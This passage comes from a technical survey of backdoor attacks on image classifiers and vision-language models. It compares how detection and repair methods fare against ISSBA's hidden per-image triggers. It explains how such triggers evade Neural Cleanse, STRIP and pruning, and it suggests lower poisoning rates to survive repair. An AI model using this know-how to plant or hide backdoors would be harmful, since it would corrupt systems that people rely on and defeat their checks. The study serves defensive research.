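Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes 20, 95, 97, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102, 103 and 105. The median is 99.5 and the median distance from it is 2.5, so the smallest mask has an index of about 21, above the usual threshold of 2. This method works only if a single small trigger succeeds on nearly every image and only a few classes have such a trigger. Li, Xue and colleagues violated the last condition by giving all 43 traffic-sign classes a hidden trigger, so that no class stands out.

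STRIP checks inputs one at a time while the model is in use. It overlays the suspicious image with a series of clean pictures, classifies each mixture and averages the results. If *p*<sub>c</sub> is the average probability of class *c*, the randomness of the answers is the entropy

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c .$$

With ten classes, the entropy *H* is 0 if every mixture gets the same label and 3.3 if the labels are spread evenly over all ten. Overlaying other pictures on an ordinary image changes its label from one mixture to the next, so its entropy is high. A bright patch that acts as a trigger keeps forcing the same label, so low entropy suggests a backdoor. This test only detects triggers that still work when another picture is laid over them.

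A defender can use fine-pruning to repair a model without first determining whether it has a backdoor. The defender runs clean images through the network, removes the neurons that hardly respond to them, and fine-tunes the rest on clean images to restore accuracy. This should work if the backdoor depends on neurons that clean images hardly activate.

Spectral signatures needs the training set as well as a model trained on it. For each class, the defender collects the features *h*(*x*) that the network computes for the images with that label, subtracts their average *h̄*, and finds the direction *v* along which they vary most. Each image gets an outlier score:

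$$\big(v\cdot(h(x)-\bar h)\big)^2 .$$

The defender discards the images with the highest scores and retrains the model from scratch. This works only if the poisoned images form a separate group from the genuine members of the class and are fewer in number.

### The argument that these defences need a fixed trigger

Li, Li and colleagues designed ISSBA to exploit a weakness they saw in all of these methods. The attack encodes one string separately into each image. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, they argue that Neural Cleanse can only find a pattern that works on any image, and that STRIP relies on the trigger still working when the background changes. They are more tentative about pruning, suggesting that a simple fixed trigger may need only a few independent neurons, while a varying one is more complicated and may use some of the same neurons as ordinary images.

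They tested the argument on ImageNet and on faces, again with the white square and its faint blended version for comparison. After they pruned 20 per cent of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, ISSBA's success rate stayed above 95 per cent on both datasets, while the blended square's fell below 10 per cent. Neural Cleanse reconstructed something like the white square, in the right corner, for the two older attacks, but produced meaningless patterns for ISSBA. Under STRIP, ISSBA's images had higher entropy than those of the other attacks. Spectral signatures gave unexpectedly high outlier scores to clean images, so a defender relying on the scores would have discarded clean images instead of poisoned ones.

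SentiNet and DF-TND also failed against ISSBA. SentiNet uses heat maps to find the regions that most influence the model's answer, and looks for one that recurs across images. It located both squares but could not find ISSBA's trigger, which has no particular location. DF-TND calculates a disturbance that misleads the model on any image and checks whether one class gains far more than the rest. ISSBA's target class did not gain the most, even after Li, Li and colleagues tuned the method's settings to favour the defender.

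Abbasi and colleagues come to a similar view in their survey: reverse-engineering tools work against reusable patches but struggle with sample-specific triggers.

### Varying, or merely large and faint?

These experiments do not isolate the effect of varying the trigger from image to image. Both comparison triggers were the same square, 20 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide, while ISSBA's trigger covers the whole image. A fair test would include a fixed pattern as faint and widespread as ISSBA's.

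ISSBA's triggers nearly always worked when moved from one face to another, so almost any one of them serves as a universal trigger on faces. Neural Cleanse should therefore have had a universal trigger to find, but it still failed on faces, more likely because of the trigger's size than its variation.

By a rough calculation, even a completely fixed trigger of ISSBA's kind would need a mask about eleven times as large as the white square's, which would be much less likely to stand out from the masks of clean classes. The square's mask needs a weight of 1 at 400 pixels, for a total of 400. ISSBA typically changes a value by 11 levels. If the mask's pattern differs from the picture by 128 levels, a change of 11 takes a weight of only about 0.09, but it needs that weight at all 50,176 pixels, for a total of about 4,300.

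STRIP also has trouble with faint triggers. If it mixes the two pictures equally, an 11-level change shrinks to between five and six levels and is harder to pick out against the detail of the overlaid picture, while a white square remains easy to see. On ImageNet the variation probably matters too, since swapped triggers usually failed there.

The outlier scores may have a simpler explanation still. At ISSBA's poisoning rate of 10 per cent, about 95 per cent of the images in the ImageNet target class are poisoned. Suppose the clean and poisoned images form two tight groups a distance *d* apart, and the poisoned share of the class is *q*. The class average then lies *qd* from the clean group and (1 − *q*)*d* from the poisoned group, so the scores are

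$$q^2d^2\ \text{(clean)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-q)^2d^2\ \text{(poisoned)}.$$

With *q* = 0.95, a clean image's score is about 360 times as high as a poisoned one's. High scores for clean images would then mean that the network separates the two groups very well and that the defender is discarding clean images instead of poisoned ones. It is unclear whether Li, Li and colleagues computed the scores over the whole class or only over the 50 clean and 50 poisoned images they display. In an evenly split sample, the two groups would score the same, so the method could not work on any trigger.

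### What triggered images have in common inside the model

A trigger can differ in every image and still produce the same effect a few layers later. A classifier's last layer gives class *c* the score *w*<sub>c</sub> · *h*(*x*) + *b*<sub>c</sub>, where *h*(*x*) is the image's feature vector and *w*<sub>c</sub> and *b*<sub>c</sub> are fixed. Every triggered image that gets the target label must therefore have features that score higher for the target than for any other class. Genuine images of the target class have such features too, but the network derives them from different evidence. If the target is "goldfish", the network responds to scales and fins in a real goldfish but to traces of embedding in a triggered dumbbell, so a defender may be able to tell the two apart at some layer.

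*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that different backdoor attacks leave a common trace in a model's neurons. The benchmark covers 20 attacks, including ISSBA (listed as SSBA), and 32 defences. In one analysis, Wu and colleagues gave a backdoored model equal numbers of clean and triggered images and identified the images that activated each neuron most strongly. For each layer, they recorded the highest share of triggered images among any neuron's top images. A share near 1 means that some neuron responds almost exclusively to triggered images. Across three network designs, this measure rose and fell with the attack's success rate, which suggests that a model with an effective backdoor tends to have neurons that single out its triggers.

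Researchers measured how steeply a model's error rises when its weights change slightly. For ISSBA and two other attacks with varying triggers, the error on triggered images could rise very steeply, while the error on clean images usually did not. This suggests that small changes to the weights would disturb the backdoor. The fixed BadNets patch showed the same steepness, so the effect is not limited to varying triggers.

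### Independent tests of ISSBA

Abad, Tajalli and colleagues tested ISSBA against two of the four defences in a 2023 paper also called *SoK* (for "systematization of knowledge"). They used CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to 128 by 128 pixels and four networks already trained on other images, and poisoned at most 2 per cent of the data. ISSBA was weaker than in its original tests. Its success rate was at most 90 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for BadNets.

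Neural Cleanse flagged the ISSBA model as backdoored for three of the four networks, although it identified more than one target class. It did hardly better on BadNets, missing one backdoored model and identifying the wrong target in another. Fine-pruning worked on every network, but the pruning was unnecessary because ISSBA's success rate collapsed after fine-tuning alone for a tenth of the original number of epochs. With pruning, the success rate stayed around 10 per cent, about chance level.

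*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) compares a detector based on internal features with six older defences. One of these is fine-pruning, adapted to flag an input when the repaired model's output differs from the original's. With 95 per cent of the dormant neurons pruned, this caught 94.8 to 99.0 per cent of triggered images for each of six attacks, including ISSBA. It also flagged 16 to 23 per cent of clean images, so the repair had damaged the model. Li, Li and colleagues pruned at most 20 per cent of the neurons and describe no fine-tuning afterwards.

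*BackdoorMBTI* (2024), another benchmark, gives figures for ISSBA before and after five repairs on a ResNet-18 classifier. ABL is a training method described below, and CLP prunes neurons by examining their weights, without any data. The last column is a summary score that Wu and colleagues use in BackdoorBench:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\max(0,\text{fall in attack success})-\max(0,\text{fall in clean accuracy})+1}{2}.$$

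A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores close to 1.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Triggered images classified correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.90% | 99.92% | 0.08% | – |
| Fine-tuning | 79.27% | 2.68% | 76.56% | 0.99 |
| CLP | 76.74% | 2.50% | 75.54% | 0.98 |
| ABL | 58.85% | 0.01% | 66.86% | 0.90 |
| Neural Cleanse | 48.12% | 6.46% | 16.89% | 0.82 |
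| Fine-pruning | 27.14% | 41.08% | 15.07% | 0.54 |

Plain fine-tuning did best, as in the 2023 experiments. Neural Cleanse's score is respectable even though the repaired model gets more than half of all clean images wrong, so the score should never be used alone. Fine-pruning did poorly, but its result was not stable. When some training data was mislabelled, it cut ISSBA's success rate to 0.03 per cent and kept clean accuracy at 77.12 per cent, though it restored the right answer for only 39.12 per cent of triggered images.

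STRIP did as badly against ISSBA as Li, Li and colleagues had predicted. With mislabelled data, it caught 11.2 per cent of ISSBA images, compared with 84.2 per cent of BadNets images. Activation clustering, which splits each class's features into two groups and treats the smaller as poisoned, caught 29.6 per cent of ISSBA images and 33.6 per cent of BadNets images. It detected both poorly, and varying the trigger made little difference.

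| Defence | Attack authors' result for ISSBA | Independent result for ISSBA |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Evades it better than BadNets does | The same: about one triggered image in ten caught |
| Neural Cleanse | Meaningless reconstructed triggers | Backdoor flagged in three networks of four, target class uncertain |
| Fine-pruning | Over 95% success after 20% pruning | Success near chance in one study, 0.03% to 41.08% in another |

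The fixed-trigger argument is thus supported for STRIP, partly supported for Neural Cleanse, and poorly supported for fine-pruning. The comparison is inexact because the original experiments used larger photographs, more classes and a higher poisoning rate than the 2023 study. Wu and colleagues found that most defences did much worse on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on three datasets of smaller or simpler images, so models backdoored with ISSBA may well be harder to repair under the original experimental conditions.

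Fine-tuning does not remove every hidden trigger. Imperio and IAG, which train the trigger generator together with the model, kept most of their attack success after fine-tuning. In ISSBA, by contrast, the attacker only supplies data and cannot influence how deeply the model learns the trigger.

### How the poisoning rate changes the outcome

Wu and colleagues tested poisoning rates from 0.1 to 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 and found that whether a higher rate makes a backdoor harder to remove depends on the defence. Against spectral signatures and activation clustering, attacks generally did better at higher rates. Wu and colleagues think this is because more poisoned images slip past the filter. The same would happen if poisoned images were no longer the minority in the target class.

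As the poisoning rate increased, the attack success rate after repair by fine-tuning, fine-pruning or Neural Cleanse first rose and then fell sharply. In one clean-label attack examined by Wu and colleagues, a model backdoored at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent already classified 99 per cent of the fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning had little to correct and barely changed the weights. At 10 per cent, the model classified only 92 per cent correctly, and fine-tuning changed it enough to break the backdoor. An attacker worried about repair might do better with a poisoning rate below the 10 per cent used in ISSBA's main experiments.

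Neural Cleanse's detection step is also very unstable from run to run. Wu and colleagues repeated the method five times, changing only the random starting point. The repair greatly reduced the attack's success rate in runs that detected the backdoor, but the backdoor remained in the others.

### Training on suspect data without learning the backdoor

A defender who has the poisoned training set can change the training itself. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) relies on networks usually learning a trigger sooner than they learn to recognise objects. It tracks the error on each training image during the first epochs, sets aside the 1 per cent of images whose error drops fastest, and later trains the model to get those images wrong. The trigger can look different in each image, as long as it is easy to learn. In BackdoorMBTI, ABL reduced ISSBA's success rate to 0.01 per cent but also lowered clean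 accuracy by 19 percentage points.

The weak point of Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) is how it selects the images to set aside as suspected poison. For the clean-label attack at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, all 500 images it set aside were poisoned. At 5 per cent, none were, and the backdoor survived.

Decoupling, or DBD, first trains the network to represent images by self-supervised learning, which uses no labels. A dumbbell with a hidden string and a false "goldfish" label should therefore end up among the other dumbbells. When the defender then trains a classifier on these representations, the false labels produce large errors. DBD discards the labels that produce large errors and completes the training with the rest. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) reports attack success rates below 2 per cent in every test, and mostly below 0.5 per cent.

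DBD depends on triggered images scattering when the model is trained without labels. *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (2023) describes attacks whose triggered images still clustered after this self-supervised stage, and DBD failed against them. A watermark encoder that leaves a similar texture in every picture could cause such clustering, and GhostEncoder exploits this possibility.

### Reconstructing triggers that cover the image

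Researchers have since tried to extend Neural Cleanse's search beyond patches. *InverTune* (2025) applies it to the image–text model CLIP. It usually takes a few hundred steps to find a mask and pattern that reproduce the backdoor's effect on CLIP's features, then uses them to locate and retune the affected parts of the model. It is also designed to handle triggers spread over the whole image.

*Isolate Trigger* (2025) deals with attacks that hide the trigger among features already in the source image. An imprecise search tends to recover those features instead of the trigger. In the paper's tests, more precise reconstruction was associated with better detection and repair, but triggers that fill the image, as most steganographic triggers do, remained much harder to detect and remove.

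Both methods look for a pattern that can stand in for the trigger, and neither needs the message. Even a poor stand-in can help with repair. *Isolate Trigger* notes that once the target class is known, training the model to ignore randomly generated images in place of the trigger brings the attack's success rate below 30 per cent. An attacker with many attempts could still use the weakened backdoor.

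### Asking a vision-language model nonsense

A vision-language model has no fixed list of classes to search, but the defender can vary the question given with the image. *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports that a backdoored model paid more attention to the image, and less to the question, when the image carried a trigger. The paper's detector, Trap on Text, keeps the image and replaces every word or part of a word in the question with a random one.

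A clean model should then give a different and less confident answer. A model under the control of a trigger should go on repeating the attacker's answer. Trap on Text first checks whether the two answers share a phrase of some minimum length. If they do, it compares the model's confidence, measured as the entropy of its word choices averaged over the answer. With *a* for the original answer and *ã* for the answer to the scrambled question, it rejects the input when

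$$|H(a)-H(\tilde a)|<\tau .$$

The method works without clean reference images or access to the weights, but it needs the model's probability for each word, which some online services don't provide.

Rong and colleagues fine-tuned two models on science questions with pictures and poisoned 10 per cent of the examples. The trigger always led to the same refusal, "I can't answer this question." Each cell gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate, with DiffPure's image purification for comparison:

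| Model and trigger | No defence | DiffPure | Trap on Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, patch | 90.23% / 98.66% | 81.71% / 78.08% | 90.22% / 0.00% |
| LLaVA, blended picture | 89.89% / 99.70% | 82.85% / 77.24% | 89.89% / 0.00% |
| InternVL, patch | 98.07% / 98.90% | 86.07% / 77.98% | 98.07% / 0.12% |
| InternVL, blended picture | 98.22% / 99.55% | 84.09% / 87.20% | 98.22% / 0.00% |

These strong results held up when the attacker adapted. The patch's success rate on LLaVA fell from 97.67 to 3.78 per cent when the backdoor chose among several wordings of the refusal. When the trigger also required an unrelated word such as "banana" in the question, the success rate fell from 32.02 to 4.46 per cent. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, 4.77 per cent of patched images still triggered the backdoor.

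Rong and colleagues did not test a steganographic trigger, but invisibility alone should not defeat Trap on Text, because the method does not depend on what the trigger looks like. The output that the attacker wants may matter more. IAG makes a model point to the attacker's object whatever the user asks, and Trap on Text tests for exactly this kind of output, which stays the same when the question changes. FreqDoor inserts a sentence into an otherwise normal answer. That sentence would recur after scrambling, but the rest of the answer would change, and the average confidence with it, so the second check could let the input pass. Captioning could cause false alarms, because a clean model asked to describe a picture might describe it in much the same words when the request is gibberish.

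### A region-by-region defence for CLIP

Many vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder as their eyes, and a backdoor there can spread to every system built on it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, propose a defence that needs only the encoder's outputs. It resembles their method TRIM, which fills in suspicious parts of an image. The new method, CLIPGuard, works in four stages:

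1. Divide the image into a grid, mask one cell at a time, and measure how far the encoder's output moves.
2. Run a segmentation model on the cells that moved it most, to get the outlines of possible triggers.
3. Fill in each candidate region with plausible content. Score the region by how far this moves the output and how much it lowers the match with the texts that CLIP had ranked highest.
4. Keep the filled-in version of every region whose score exceeds a threshold.

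They poisoned 10 per cent of the images used to fine-tune a CLIP encoder and tested seven kinds of trigger on STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on ten ImageNet classes. The table shows four of them, again with clean accuracy first:

| Trigger | STL-10, before | STL-10, after | ImageNet classes, before | ImageNet classes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 91.13% / 98.18% | 86.34% / 2.90% | 61.56% / 93.18% | 57.28% / 4.13% |
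| Blended overlay | 90.56% / 97.34% | 84.32% / 6.19% | 57.70% / 99.40% | 57.62% / 5.92% |
| Clean-label | 89.14% / 98.67% | 82.03% / 1.05% | 56.17% / 99.90% | 51.50% / 2.10% |
| BadCLIP | 88.60% / 98.23% | 81.67% / 3.34% | 58.60% / 98.80% | 55.34% / 2.13% |

CLIPGuard lowers clean accuracy by several points and, with an 8 by 8 grid, takes 0.16 seconds per image on STL-10 and 0.95 seconds on the ImageNet classes. It had the lowest attack success rate in nearly every comparison with four other defences. The exception was the blended overlay on the ImageNet classes, where PAR, a retraining method, reduced the rate to 2.13 per cent.

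None of the seven triggers is steganographic. A message spread over the whole picture would pose the same problem for CLIPGuard as for TRIM, because masking one cell of an 8 by 8 grid would remove only 1/64 of the trigger, and perhaps no cell would stand out.

Benchmarks have not filled this gap. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) compares twelve attacks on two vision-language models, but none of its image triggers hides a message. With about 1 per cent of the data poisoned, a picture blended into the image made LLaVA refuse to answer 97.3 per cent of the time, while a small patch never made it refuse. A model may therefore not learn even a visible trigger when little of its data is poisoned. *SoK* surveyed 183 defence papers and found that researchers seldom test stealthy triggers, or attackers who know the defence and adapt to it. Its own experiments, which number more than 3,000, cover five attacks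 but not ISSBA.
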